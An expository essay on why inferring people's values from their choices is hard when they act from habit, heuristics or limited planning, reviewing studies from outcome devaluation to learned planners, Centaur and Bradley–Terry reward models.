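The theory predicts that people will use the highest-scoring heuristic their brain can run. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) describes the same trade-off as one between the harm from errors and the computation needed to avoid them.

Suppose that looking one, two or three steps ahead leads to choices worth 6, 9 and 10, and that each step of planning reduces that value by 2. The net values are 4, 5 and 4, so the person should look two steps ahead. If the stakes are three times as high, the choices are worth 18, 27 and 30, the net values are 16, 23 and 24, and the person should look three steps ahead. A model with a fixed horizon would not predict this change. Banerjee and colleagues' model of attention similarly subtracts 1 for each object that the driver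 keeps in mind.

According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), recent proposals for aligning AI with people have adopted resource rationality because human cognitive abilities are limited. A weakness of this approach is that someone still has to specify the resources and the penalties for using them. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) lists memory, thinking time and physical effort among the resources that researchers have proposed. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), Ho and Griffiths acknowledge that the approach shifts the assumption of rationality from choosing actions to choosing how to think, and that researchers must state explicitly what the resources are.

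This brings back the original ambiguity in inferring values. The person who looks two steps ahead may care three times as much about the outcome and find thinking three times as hard. Their choices would then be worth 18, 27 and 30 before subtracting 6 for the effort of each step, and two steps would still be best. An observer who sees only how far they look ahead can't tell someone who cares a great deal but finds planning hard from someone who cares little and finds it easy.

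Experiments can help by changing how hard it is to think a decision through while keeping the stakes the same, for example by giving people less time. If someone plans much less carefully under time pressure, their earlier care probably took a lot of effort. But this works only if people adjust how much they think when thinking becomes harder or easier. Someone who has made the same choice hundreds of times may no longer consider whether more thought is worth the effort.

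## What if people act from habit or by rules of thumb?

An observer who knows how a short-sighted or inattentive person calculates can work backwards from the person's choices to their values. This may not be possible with a *habit*, an action that a situation triggers because the person has repeated it there, whether or not it is still worth doing. A commuter who turns left out of the car park every evening may not be calculating anything. A rule of thumb does involve a calculation, but a simple one that may leave out most of what the person cares about.

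A completely habitual person is like the indifferent planner in the cake example, which ignores the reward function. A reward function that makes the habitual action look sensible might not describe anything the person wants now. To learn the person's values from the action, the observer would have to know how the habit began, or what the person would do if they stopped to think.

### Testing whether an action is a habit

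Psychologists test for habits by changing what an action is worth and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a study by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. When the rats got the lever back, moderately trained rats stopped pressing it, but extensively trained rats carried on.

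This is an *outcome devaluation* test. In the final stage, pressing the lever produces no food, so the rats can't learn then that they no longer like it. They can adjust only by connecting the lever with the food and the food with the illness. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a recent version of the test, which compares how often mice press after filling up on the flavour they had worked for with how often they press after filling up on a different one. The mice are full in both cases, so fullness alone can't explain a difference.

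Producing habits in people this way has proved difficult. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would receive no more shocks. Students who had practiced longer were no more likely to keep protecting it.

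Tricomi and colleagues found stronger habits after three days of training than after one, but three later studies failed to replicate this. In two of them, many people kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, even with only one day of training. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 students but used money instead of snacks, so pressing the wrong key meant a loss. Most students adjusted their behaviour, and those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

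Devaluation tests therefore work in the opposite direction to IRL. The experimenter has to know what the person wants in order to find out whether they are acting from habit. If the experimenter is wrong about that, an ordinary desire for a snack looks like a habit. De Wit and colleagues add that even when someone does ignore a change in value, the test cannot show whether they have a strong habit or are just bad at acting on their goals.

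### Repeating what paid off

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a different test, now known as the two-step task. On each of 201 trials, 17 people chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to one of two coloured screens 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. On that screen they made another choice, which could win them money. The chances of winning changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

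Suppose the left symbol usually leads to the green screen, but this time it leads to the blue one, where the person wins. Someone who repeats whatever choice last won will choose the left symbol again, while someone who plans ahead will switch to the right symbol, which leads to the blue screen more often. Researchers call these strategies *model-free* and *model-based*, respectively, because only the planner uses a model of where each symbol leads.

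In the model that fitted best, the median person gave 61% of the weight to model-free values and 39% to model-based ones. People also tended to repeat their previous choice whether or not it had led to a reward.

The task measures how people use past rewards, but it is less clear whether it measures habits. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, 2024) point out that the constantly changing chances of winning probably prevent habits from forming. In the studies they review, people who relied more on model-free learning were not noticeably worse at adjusting when a reward lost its value.

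### Does a habit contain a value?

Many researchers nevertheless treat model-free learning as a theory of habit. On this view, the person stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each experience. Leaving out later steps, the rule in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* becomes

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × [r − Q(a)]

where r is the reward just received and α is the learning rate. A habit is then an action with a high stored value, which may be out of date.

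Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in *Habits without values* (2019) that habits come from repetition alone. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a version of this idea in which each action has a habit strength, H. After each choice,

H(chosen action) ← H + α × (1 − H)

H(other action) ← H + α × (0 − H)

Reward does not appear in either line. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with habit strength in place of value. An observer who fits an ordinary Boltzmann model to this person's choices will recover the habit strengths and mistake them for values.

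Suppose a commuter has driven home by the same road for years. If habits are stored values, a machine can infer that the road has usually been good compared with the others the commuter has tried, but it learns nothing about a road that opened last week. If habits come from repetition alone, the machine learns only that the commuter has used the road often. The commuter may have chosen it carefully at first, or it may have been the only road.

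The theories also imply different kinds of help. If the old road becomes slow and α is 0.1, seven bad trips will close about half the gap between its stored value and its new one. On the repetition view, those trips strengthen the habit. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) similarly explains that if habits were mainly about value, relearning the value of the outcome should be enough to change them. If habits depend on repetition instead, a helper would need to get the commuter to practise the better road.

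There is decent evidence that repetition itself strengthens habits. Nebe and colleagues varied how often people chose an option separately from how much it paid, and people formed stronger habits for the options they had chosen more often. But they found no evidence that different laboratory measures of habit agree with one another or with people's reports of their daily lives. A machine that relied on one measure might therefore reach a quite different answer than if it had used another.

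In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) analysed seven datasets from 594 people. Most of them had to learn which of three keys went with each of several pictures. People avoided keys that had been wrong before when they had few pictures to learn, but mostly stopped doing so when they had six. The model that fitted best combined a fast but limited memory for what had worked with a slow process that strengthened the habit of pressing whichever key the person chose, right or wrong.

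Collins also used simulations to show why this process is easy to mistake for stored values. If memory steers someone towards good actions often enough, they will repeat them, and their habits will come to favour the most rewarding ones. A habit can therefore be good evidence of what someone wanted when they formed it, even if it stores no value. Collins does not rule out that people also store values, especially in other tasks.

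Balleine and Dezfouli object to the repetition view in *Hierarchical Action Control*. They cite an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions. Devaluing a reward did not affect the individual actions, which made them seem habitual, but the rats performed the sequence leading to that reward less often. A commuter may likewise make each turn automatically after deliberately choosing the route. A machine that classed the whole journey as a habit would then discard good evidence about what the commuter wants.

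### The commuter and the faster road

Suppose a new road opens that would get the commuter home 10 minutes sooner, but they still take the old road on 90% of days. Let every five minutes of driving lower a route's value by 1, and let β be 1. Under a Boltzmann model, these choices imply that the old road is worth log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, more than the new one. The extra driving time lowers the old road's value by 2, so something else about it must add 4.2, enough to offset 21 minutes of driving. A helper that believed this might suggest slower routes with better scenery.

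Now suppose the commuter acts from habit with probability h, in which case they always take the old road, and otherwise follows the Boltzmann formula:

P(old road) = h + (1 − h) × P(old road | no habit)

If h is 0.8, they must take the old road half the time when they actually choose, so they value the two roads equally. If h is about 0.89, their behaviour fits someone who cares only about getting home quickly. Any value of h up to 0.9 can fit the observed 90% if the machine adjusts the rewards to match, and watching them for another year would not narrow the range.

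The explanations make different predictions once the situation changes:

| Chance of acting from habit (h) | Value of old road minus new road | Use of old road now | If it becomes 10 minutes slower | If the commuter starts somewhere with no habitual route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 55% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 90% | 68% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.89 | −2 | 90% | 89% | 12% |

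Making the old road slower is a kind of devaluation test. It works here because the model assumes that a habit overrides any preference, however strong. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, use a model in which habits and rewards are combined:

P(action | reward) ∝ P(reward | action) × P(action)

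The probability of an action depends only on how often the person has done it before. Legler and colleagues tested the model on 70 people who moved a character around a grid to collect a target number of points. A combination of seeking rewards and repeating earlier sequences of moves best explained their choices, though people varied a lot in how strongly they tended to repeat.

Suppose the reward term follows the Boltzmann formula, and past repetition alone would make the commuter take the old road 98.5% of the time. A commuter with this habit who cares only about time would take it 90% of the time. If the old road became 10 minutes slower, they would take it 55% of the time, and so would a commuter with no habit who loves the old road. In this model, a habit works like an extra liking for the road, so changing the travel time cannot distinguish the two.

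Starting from an unfamiliar place does separate them under both models, because it removes the trigger for the habit. The machine still has to assume that the move changes nothing else the commuter cares about and that the commuter knows the new road exists.

That assumption can easily be wrong. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied a two-day strike in February 2014 that closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. They identified 6,946 people who had made the same journey on all ten working mornings observed before the strike. A week after the stations reopened, people whose journeys had changed during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be making a different journey. But those people may have been readier to change anyway. When Larcom and colleagues instead compared people by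 whether their usual stations had closed, the difference was 2.6 points.

Either figure suggests that some people's regular journeys had not been the ones they liked best. But Larcom and colleagues do not think habit was the main reason. They found a larger effect where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that people had not known about the better route. They also thought two days was too short for habits to change. Closing a familiar route can therefore show that someone didn't especially want it, without showing whether they had used it out of habit or ignorance.

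A machine might also look for signs that someone is acting from habit. People rely on habits more when they are hurried or have a lot on their minds. But a quick choice alone is not clear evidence of habit, because people also choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option, as Gershman and colleagues point out.

Human observers are not a reliable guide either. In one of Gershman and colleagues' experiments, 264 people watched someone take the same route home two or eight times before a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen the route twice, 94% expected the person to take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen it eight times. In a separate study of virtual mazes, most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that people too readily assume that others are planning. A machine that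 learned from human judgements of behaviour could make the same mistake.

### Choosing a flat by one number

Rules of thumb cause a different problem, because the person does make a choice but may ignore things that matter to them. With a *lexicographic* rule, they rank the attributes of the options by importance and pick the option that is best on the top attribute. They look at the next attribute only to break a tie. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) uses a version of this rule in which small differences also count as ties. The person picks the left option over the right if

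x(left) − x(right) > ε

where x is the score on the attribute they are considering and ε is the smallest difference they notice. With a *satisficing* rule, an idea of Herbert Simon's, the person takes the first option that is good enough and stops looking.

Suppose someone is choosing between three flats and makes 40 journeys to or from work each month:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey each way |
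|---|---|---|
| A | £990 | 60 minutes |
| B | £1,000 | 20 minutes |
| C | £1,300 | 10 minutes |

If the person values their time at £10 an hour, B is clearly the best choice, but they will take A if they look only at the rent. A trade-off model assumes that they weighed rent against travel time. B would have saved them almost 27 hours a month for £10, so the model's estimate of the value they place on their time is less than 38p an hour.

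The same person might instead accept any flat under £1,400 and happen to see C first. Compared with B, C costs £300 more and saves less than 7 hours a month. The model now infers that they value an hour at more than £45. The person's values are the same in both cases, so the difference between the two estimates comes entirely from the rule they used.

Allowing for random mistakes would not help for long, because someone who looks only at the rent makes the same mistake every time, like the student who always starts late.

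Changing the journey times would not reveal the error, because someone who never looks at them and someone who does not mind travelling will both keep choosing the cheapest flat. A helper could instead show the travel time next to the rent, or ask the person to imagine the journey before they decide. If they then switch to B, they had probably overlooked the journey. If they still choose A, the helper has more reason to think they do not mind it.

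### When people change their rule

A machine that learns which rule someone uses cannot apply it everywhere, because people change how they decide. In Legler and colleagues' task, participants could always use a default sequence of moves. Afterwards, 22 of the 70 said they used the default when its points were close enough to the target and otherwise searched for something better. This resembles satisficing with a threshold, although the evidence is only what people reported about one game.

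Experimental evidence also suggests that people move between habit and planning. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe studies in which the same people fell back on a practised response when they had to act fast but adjusted to a change when they had more time. In Collins's data, as the number of pictures increased, people relied less on their memory of what had worked. The commuter's h might therefore be high on a tired Friday evening and low on the morning of a job interview. If the machine treats h as constant, it may infer that the commuter's wants change from day to day.

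Few studies of value inference explicitly model habits or heuristics. One recent exception is *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), which criticises most earlier alignment work for not considering whether its models capture how people decide. Its method uses each person's choices to learn a separate decision rule for them, including how they transform the features of the options before comparing them. This could in principle reveal that someone ignores rent differences below a certain threshold, without a researcher specifying that threshold in advance.

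Machine learning researchers have also studied habits as a way to make machines faster. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) trains an agent to act without its slow planner. The agent's "habit" generates several possible actions, and a learned critic picks the one it scores highest. This kind of habit still involves comparing values, so a method for interpreting it might not work for a commuter who takes the old road simply because they took it yesterday.

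## Can a machine learn how people plan instead of being told?

To infer what a short-sighted or habit-driven person wants, a researcher normally has to decide in advance which limits that person has. In 2019, Shah and colleagues instead tested letting the machine learn from data how a person plans, including any biases. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, so they looked for a few weak assumptions that might be enough to infer the right one.

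Shah and colleagues began by assuming that a person plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks, so the machine can use many tasks to learn a single model of how that person plans. They call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. It is also not enough to work out what a person wants, since someone who always gets what they want behaves just like someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

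A machine needs a further assumption to rule out the second person, and Shah and colleagues tried two. One is that the person plans close to optimally. The other is that the machine is told what the person wants in some of the tasks. For example, if a machine is told that a student wants to win at chess, it can learn from the student's moves how far ahead they look, and then allow for this when it infers what the student wants in other games.

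### Two ways to learn a planner

Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. Given the person's rewards, the machine can adjust the network until its policies match the person's. If the network is already trained, the machine can instead hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until the network reproduces the person's behaviour.

The first method trains the network on tasks where the person's rewards are already known. It then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks.

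The second method assumes that the person is nearly optimal. The machine generates random worlds and rewards, calculates the best behaviour in each, and trains the network to imitate it. It then uses the network to make a first guess at the person's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the network and the rewards together, so that the network can depart from optimal planning if that better fits the person's behaviour.

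Shah and colleagues tested both methods on twelve simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Six of the simulated people made no random mistakes. One planned optimally, and the other five were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident planner and an underconfident planner. The remaining six planned in the same six ways, but with Boltzmann noise added.

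Each method received 8,000 demonstrations of the person's policy, one per maze. For the first method, 7,000 of them came with the true rewards, and the machine had to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. The second method got no true rewards, but it also trained on 7,000 simulated demonstrations by an optimal agent. The researchers ran each test ten times with different random seeds.

To score a method, they computed the best policy for the rewards it inferred and measured how much true reward that policy would collect. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then used it to infer rewards without learning anything about the person's planner. They also tried an exact planner, which calculated optimal behaviour instead of approximating it with a network.

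| Method | Six people without random mistakes | Six people with random mistakes | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near rationality | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
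| Exact planner, assuming the person is optimal | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

The figures are shares of the highest possible reward. On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions, but much of their advantage came from finding out whether the person made random mistakes. For the six people who made none, learning the planner was no better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because the machine can identify the best square as long as a biased person eventually reaches it, and can then do well by going there and staying.

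The results for the noisy hyperbolic discounters are better evidence that a machine can learn a systematic bias. The method with known rewards recovered about 99% of the possible reward for both the naive and the sophisticated discounter, compared with 77% and 75% for a machine that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The method without known rewards recovered 76% and 77%, about the same as the machine that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

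### Better predictions and useless values

Learning the planner and rewards together required starting with a nearly rational planner. Without that start, a machine acting on the inferred rewards would have collected 2.6% of the maximum reward, which is within the margin of error of zero.

The method without the rational start was also the best at predicting what people would do. Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the mazes, kept the rewards where they were, and tested how often each method correctly predicted the person's next move. For the optimal person, the method without the rational start was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the method that had one. It also predicted best for each of the other eleven people. Choosing between the methods by their predictions would therefore have meant picking the one that inferred worthless rewards.

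A likely explanation is that a network and a set of rewards can develop a private code if they are learned together. The network might learn to walk towards squares marked 0.3 and away from squares marked 0.7, and the machine would then mark the goal 0.3. The predictions would be good, but anyone who read the numbers as rewards would go to the wrong place. The code was apparently more arbitrary than an exact reversal, because marking the best squares as the worst would probably have scored far below zero.

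The exact planner had the opposite problem. It recovered 98.1% of the possible reward for the optimal person but predicted only 25.7% of that person's moves. Picking at random among the five available actions would get about 20% right. Several moves are often equally good in these mazes, which makes high accuracy difficult for any method. Even so, a method can evidently identify what someone wants without predicting their moves well.

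### What the neural network cost

For the optimal person, the exact planner scored 98.1%, the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%, and the one that learned everything together scored 88.5%. These networks only approximate planning, which lowered their scores by about ten percentage points. Shah and colleagues concluded in their abstract that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the planner.

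Their results support this for people who make no random mistakes. For these people, the exact planner scored 96% on average, even though it ignored the biases that five of them had. Planning exactly while ignoring a bias therefore worked better than learning the bias with an approximate planner.

The conclusion does not hold for noisy people. The exact planner scored 8.7% for the person who was Boltzmann-rational but otherwise unbiased, and it averaged well below either learning method across all twelve people. It was the only exact planner in the comparison, so the experiment does not show how well an exact model of a noisy person would have done.

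Shah and colleagues expected the loss in accuracy to shrink as neural planners improved, and a 2019 network is a poor guide to what a current one could do. But a better network would still need the rational start or the known rewards. If anything, a more flexible planner has more ways to match people's behavior with the wrong rewards.

### Learning one person's mistakes as they make them

The experiment led Shah and colleagues to recommend a middle ground between learning the whole planner and assuming particular biases. One model of this kind comes from Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. In the usual Boltzmann model, a person makes every choice afresh, so yesterday's mistake is no guide to today's. Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that the person picks a whole policy, and that better policies are more likely:

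P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from following the policy π.

In one example, a person can walk to work by three routes, and the machine knows that they want the shortest, route B. But they take route A four days in a row. The usual model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because in that model each day's choice is independent of earlier ones. The new model predicts route A, because the first four days make it much more likely that the person's policy favours that route. The new model does not need to include the reason for the mistake, such as a bias or muscle memory.

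There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn random numbers into policies. They rewarded it for producing policies that were both good and varied. They then used these policies to simulate thousands of people, and trained a second network to predict each simulated person's next action from their earlier ones. They needed no human data for this because they already knew the goal of the task.

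They tested the model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens they tried, the usual Boltzmann model predicted people's moves no better than chance. The new model did almost as well as one trained to imitate many other players, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. An AI partner trained with the new model also cooperated better than one trained with the usual model, but only with a simulated person. Letting the AI partner remember the other player's earlier actions made little difference, which surprised the researchers.

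The idea could make a machine less confident in a wrong inference. Ten late starts by the student who prefers to start early favoured the wrong preference by 148 to 1 at β = 0.5, because each counted as a separate choice. Suppose instead that the student once adopted a rule of starting late and has followed it since. If β multiplies the value of the rule for a single paper, ten late starts are evidence of only one choice, and they favour the wrong preference by about 1.6 to 1. Laidlaw and Dragan's formula adds up rewards over time, so a mistake counts for more if it is repeated often. The size of the effect depends on how one sets β.

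The machine would still lean towards the wrong preference. Laidlaw and Dragan did not use their model to infer rewards, though they expect it to help. They point out that if a Boltzmann model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it is unlikely to recover the right reward when the reward is unknown. Their model assumes that people are usually close to optimal, and it may fail for someone who is not.

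*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes another modest extension by letting β vary from state to state. This could describe a driver who is careful in town and careless on the motorway. But the machine can infer only β multiplied by the difference in value between options, so if β can differ between two choices, the machine can no longer compare how much they matter to the person.

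### Tennis players and the wish to win

The more successful of Shah and colleagues' methods needed 7,000 mazes in which the machine already knew what the person wanted. To find real people whose goals are known, researchers often turn to sport, where the rules determine who wins. One example is the study that inferred tennis players' beliefs from their serves. Rawat and Rust consider its assumption about the players' goal reasonable.

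*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) examined how professionals choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. If a player mixes these directions in the best way, each should give the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise the player should use the better one more often. For most of the top players studied, the chances differed. The researchers calculated that better choices of direction would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. This assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, and they warn that he probably would.

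They then compared three planners, in which the server thinks about only the current serve, the current point (including the chance of a second serve), or the whole game. The second usually fitted best. The players' choices were nearly optimal given what they appeared to believe about their chances, so Anderson and colleagues attribute the poor choices mainly to false beliefs rather than poor planning.

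This conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that players want nothing but to win. If a player also wanted, say, to try out a new serve or avoid straining a shoulder, the method would treat that wish as a mistaken belief about the odds.

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used data from the same source but made the opposite assumption. Dupuy studied how much risk players take when they serve. A risky serve is harder to return but more likely to miss, and earlier research had found that players do not balance the two in the way that would win the most points. Dupuy assumes that players are perfect maximisers, so any departure from the winning strategy must reflect something they want. In the model, a player maximises

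chance of winning the point + δ × chance of winning it in a rally

where δ is how much extra the player values winning through a rally instead of with an unreturned serve.

Suppose a risky second serve wins 50% of points, including 30% in rallies, and a safe one wins 49%, including 40% in rallies. A player who cares only about winning should take the risk, but one with a δ above 0.1 should serve safely. Dupuy estimated a positive δ for 119 of 151 players, and the estimate was statistically significant for 76 of them. If players stopped caring about rallies, the model predicts that their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open would rise by $33,000, or 13.5%.

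Dupuy gives independent reasons to think that players enjoy rallies. Players often mention enjoyment in interviews. Top players also spend about 90% of their training time on rallies from the back of the court, although servers win roughly 45% of their points with unreturned serves. The interviews are relevant, but they don't establish how much enjoyment players would give up to win a point. The training time is weaker evidence, because a player who wanted only to win might also practise rallies if they were harder to improve than serves.

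The two studies examine different decisions, so they could both be right. But applied to the same decision, their methods would lead to different conclusions. A player who serves too safely may enjoy rallies or may underestimate how often the risky serve succeeds. A coach could help a player who underestimates the risky serve by showing them the statistics, but a player who enjoys rallies would win more points and have less fun if they took more risks. The coach can't tell which kind of player they have from the serves alone, even if the rules make winning the official aim of the game.

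### Ten thousand choices between gambles

Psychologists have much more control over what is at stake in an experiment. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300 problems. To give people a reason to choose well, the researchers paid each participant according to one of their gambles, picked at random.

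Many theories of such choices share one form:

value of a gamble = Σ u(payoff) × w(probability)

The function u describes how much a payoff counts for the person, and w describes how much weight they give a probability. The person then chooses between the gambles according to the Boltzmann formula. Researchers had proposed many shapes for u and w. Peterson and colleagues instead trained neural networks to find the shapes that best predicted people's choices.

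When only u could vary, the learned model predicted the more popular gamble in 81.4% of problems. Letting w vary too raised this to 82.3%. A network without this structure, which could judge each gamble in light of the other, reached 84.8%. The researchers then built a model that mixes two versions of u and two of w, depending on the gambles on offer. It reached 84.2% and was much easier to interpret than the network. One version of u gave losses more weight than equal gains, and one version of w exaggerated small probabilities, as psychologists had proposed decades earlier.

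This is good evidence that a machine can learn a planner's structure from data, given enough of it. Theories written by people predicted better than the learned ones when the data covered only as many problems as earlier experiments had used. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues later did something similar for two-player games in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025). They trained a network on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games, and it predicted people's choices better than the leading theories.

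But the data do not show which parts of the learned model describe people's mistakes. Suppose someone refuses a coin toss that would win them £110 or lose them £100. If they refuse because losing £100 really would upset them more than winning £110 would please them, the extra weight on losses belongs in their reward function. If they refuse because they wrongly expect the loss to upset them for weeks, it belongs in the planner. The curve that Peterson and colleagues learned would be the same in both cases, so a financial adviser who used it would still have to decide whether to respect the person's caution or talk them out of it.

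If a payoff's weight depends on the other gamble on offer, the model has no single value for that payoff. The machine can predict what the person will choose whichever gamble is on offer, but someone has to decide which choice, if any, reveals how much the person really cares about the payoff.

### A language model trained on 160 experiments

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to learn how people decide. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, and describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text, covering about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and trained the model to predict what each participant did next. The training took about five days on a single processor and increased the model's parameter count by only 0.15%.

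Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. It predicted these participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. On a typical choice, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for the original Llama.

They also tested Centaur on three experiments it had not trained on. One was the two-step task with magic carpets instead of the usual spaceships, another offered three options where similar training experiments had offered two, and the third tested logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in all three, and better than a specialised model in the two for which they had one. When it simulated participants in the two-step task, some repeated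 choices that had been rewarded, some planned ahead, and some mixed the two, as real participants do.

Critics dispute what Centaur's results show. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Newer research covered in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* suggests that Centaur may have been very good at memorising patterns. One researcher quoted there wanted it tested on tasks that need the same knowledge but were not part of its training. Binz and colleagues' new experiments partly meet this request, though some resemble the training experiments more closely than others.

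Another criticism matters more for inferring values. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) also reported complaints that it recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman speed. A planner is supposed to describe human limits. If someone leaves milk off a shopping list because they forgot it, a planner with superhuman memory could account for the omission only if they did not want milk.

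Centaur is also a policy rather than the kind of planner needed here, because it takes a description of a situation and predicts an action. A machine could try to turn it into a planner by changing the rewards in the description, for example making one option worth 10 points instead of 5, and recording how the predictions change. It could then look for the rewards under which Centaur's predictions match a particular person's behaviour. This might work well for someone playing for points. For someone choosing a job, the machine would first have to express everything the job offers in a form that affects Centaur's predictions the way it would affect the person's choice.

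### From the laboratory to ordinary life

A planner learned in experiments is useful for inferring values only if people plan in a similar way outside experiments. This is a much broader version of Shah and colleagues' first assumption, which is that planning stays similar from one maze to another. Binz and colleagues' tests do not establish the broader version, because they too compare one experiment with another.

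Peterson and colleagues found that people exaggerated small probabilities much less than in most earlier studies, and they think this is partly because their problems were more varied. If the strength of a bias changes when psychologists write different gambles, it could easily change again when someone buys insurance or decides whether to see a doctor.

Some biases may not appear in an experiment. The student who starts papers too late misjudges work that takes weeks. A machine could watch that student solve hundreds of five-minute puzzles and correctly learn that they plan well on puzzles. If it assumed that they plan papers equally well, it would infer that they want to miss their deadlines.

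Economists have long objected that people in laboratory experiments have too little practice and too little at stake, which is one reason they study professional athletes. But people may plan differently in different situations even when the stakes are high. A player who has served thousands of times has had far more practice than most people ever get at buying a house.

Learning a planner from experiments, like Reddy and colleagues' method for learning people's beliefs, depends on being right about what people want in the training tasks. Suppose participants in an experiment search through a series of options and usually take the first decent one, although a longer search would earn them more points. They are stopping too early if they want as many points as possible, but they may be stopping at the right time if they want a reasonable payment and to be home by five.

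A machine that assumes the participants want the points will learn that people stop searching too early. It may then watch someone rent the first acceptable flat they see, conclude that they overlooked better ones, and urge them to keep looking. But the person may have known there were better flats and preferred to have the weekend free. Because the machine was wrong about what the participants wanted, it learned the wrong account of how people in general plan, and more data from the same experiment would only make it more confident in that account.

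"Participants want the points" is therefore an assumption about values, even though it looks like part of the experimental procedure. It is often reasonable, especially if researchers pay participants or ask them what they were trying to do and can trust the answers. The assumption is safest in tasks with clear rules and a score, such as chess or a well-paid choice between two gambles. But people seldom need a machine to work out what they want in those tasks, and are more likely to need one when choosing a career or deciding how to look after a parent, where nobody can supply the true reward function for training.

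## What does a reward model trained on human ratings assume about the raters?

People can often recognise a good result without being able to produce it. The student who misses every deadline may need days to write an introduction, but can read two drafts and say which is better. Reward models rely on this ability. They require assumptions about how people judge finished drafts, but not about how far ahead people look or which habits they follow when they write, because comparing two finished drafts involves no planning.

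### From choices to scores

The usual theory is the Boltzmann formula with only two options. If outputs A and B are worth r_A and r_B to the rater, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × r_A) / (exp(β × r_A) + exp(β × r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_A − r_B)))

Researchers usually set β to 1 because it only rescales the values. This gives the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

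Suppose the student asks a chatbot how to plan a paper. Answer A, a weekly schedule, is worth 2 to the rater, and answer B, some general encouragement, is worth 1. The rater will prefer A 73% of the time. A machine uses the formula in reverse, so if raters choose A 80% of the time, it infers that A is worth log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4, more than B. The formula also makes the gaps in worth add up across comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats a third answer C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time.

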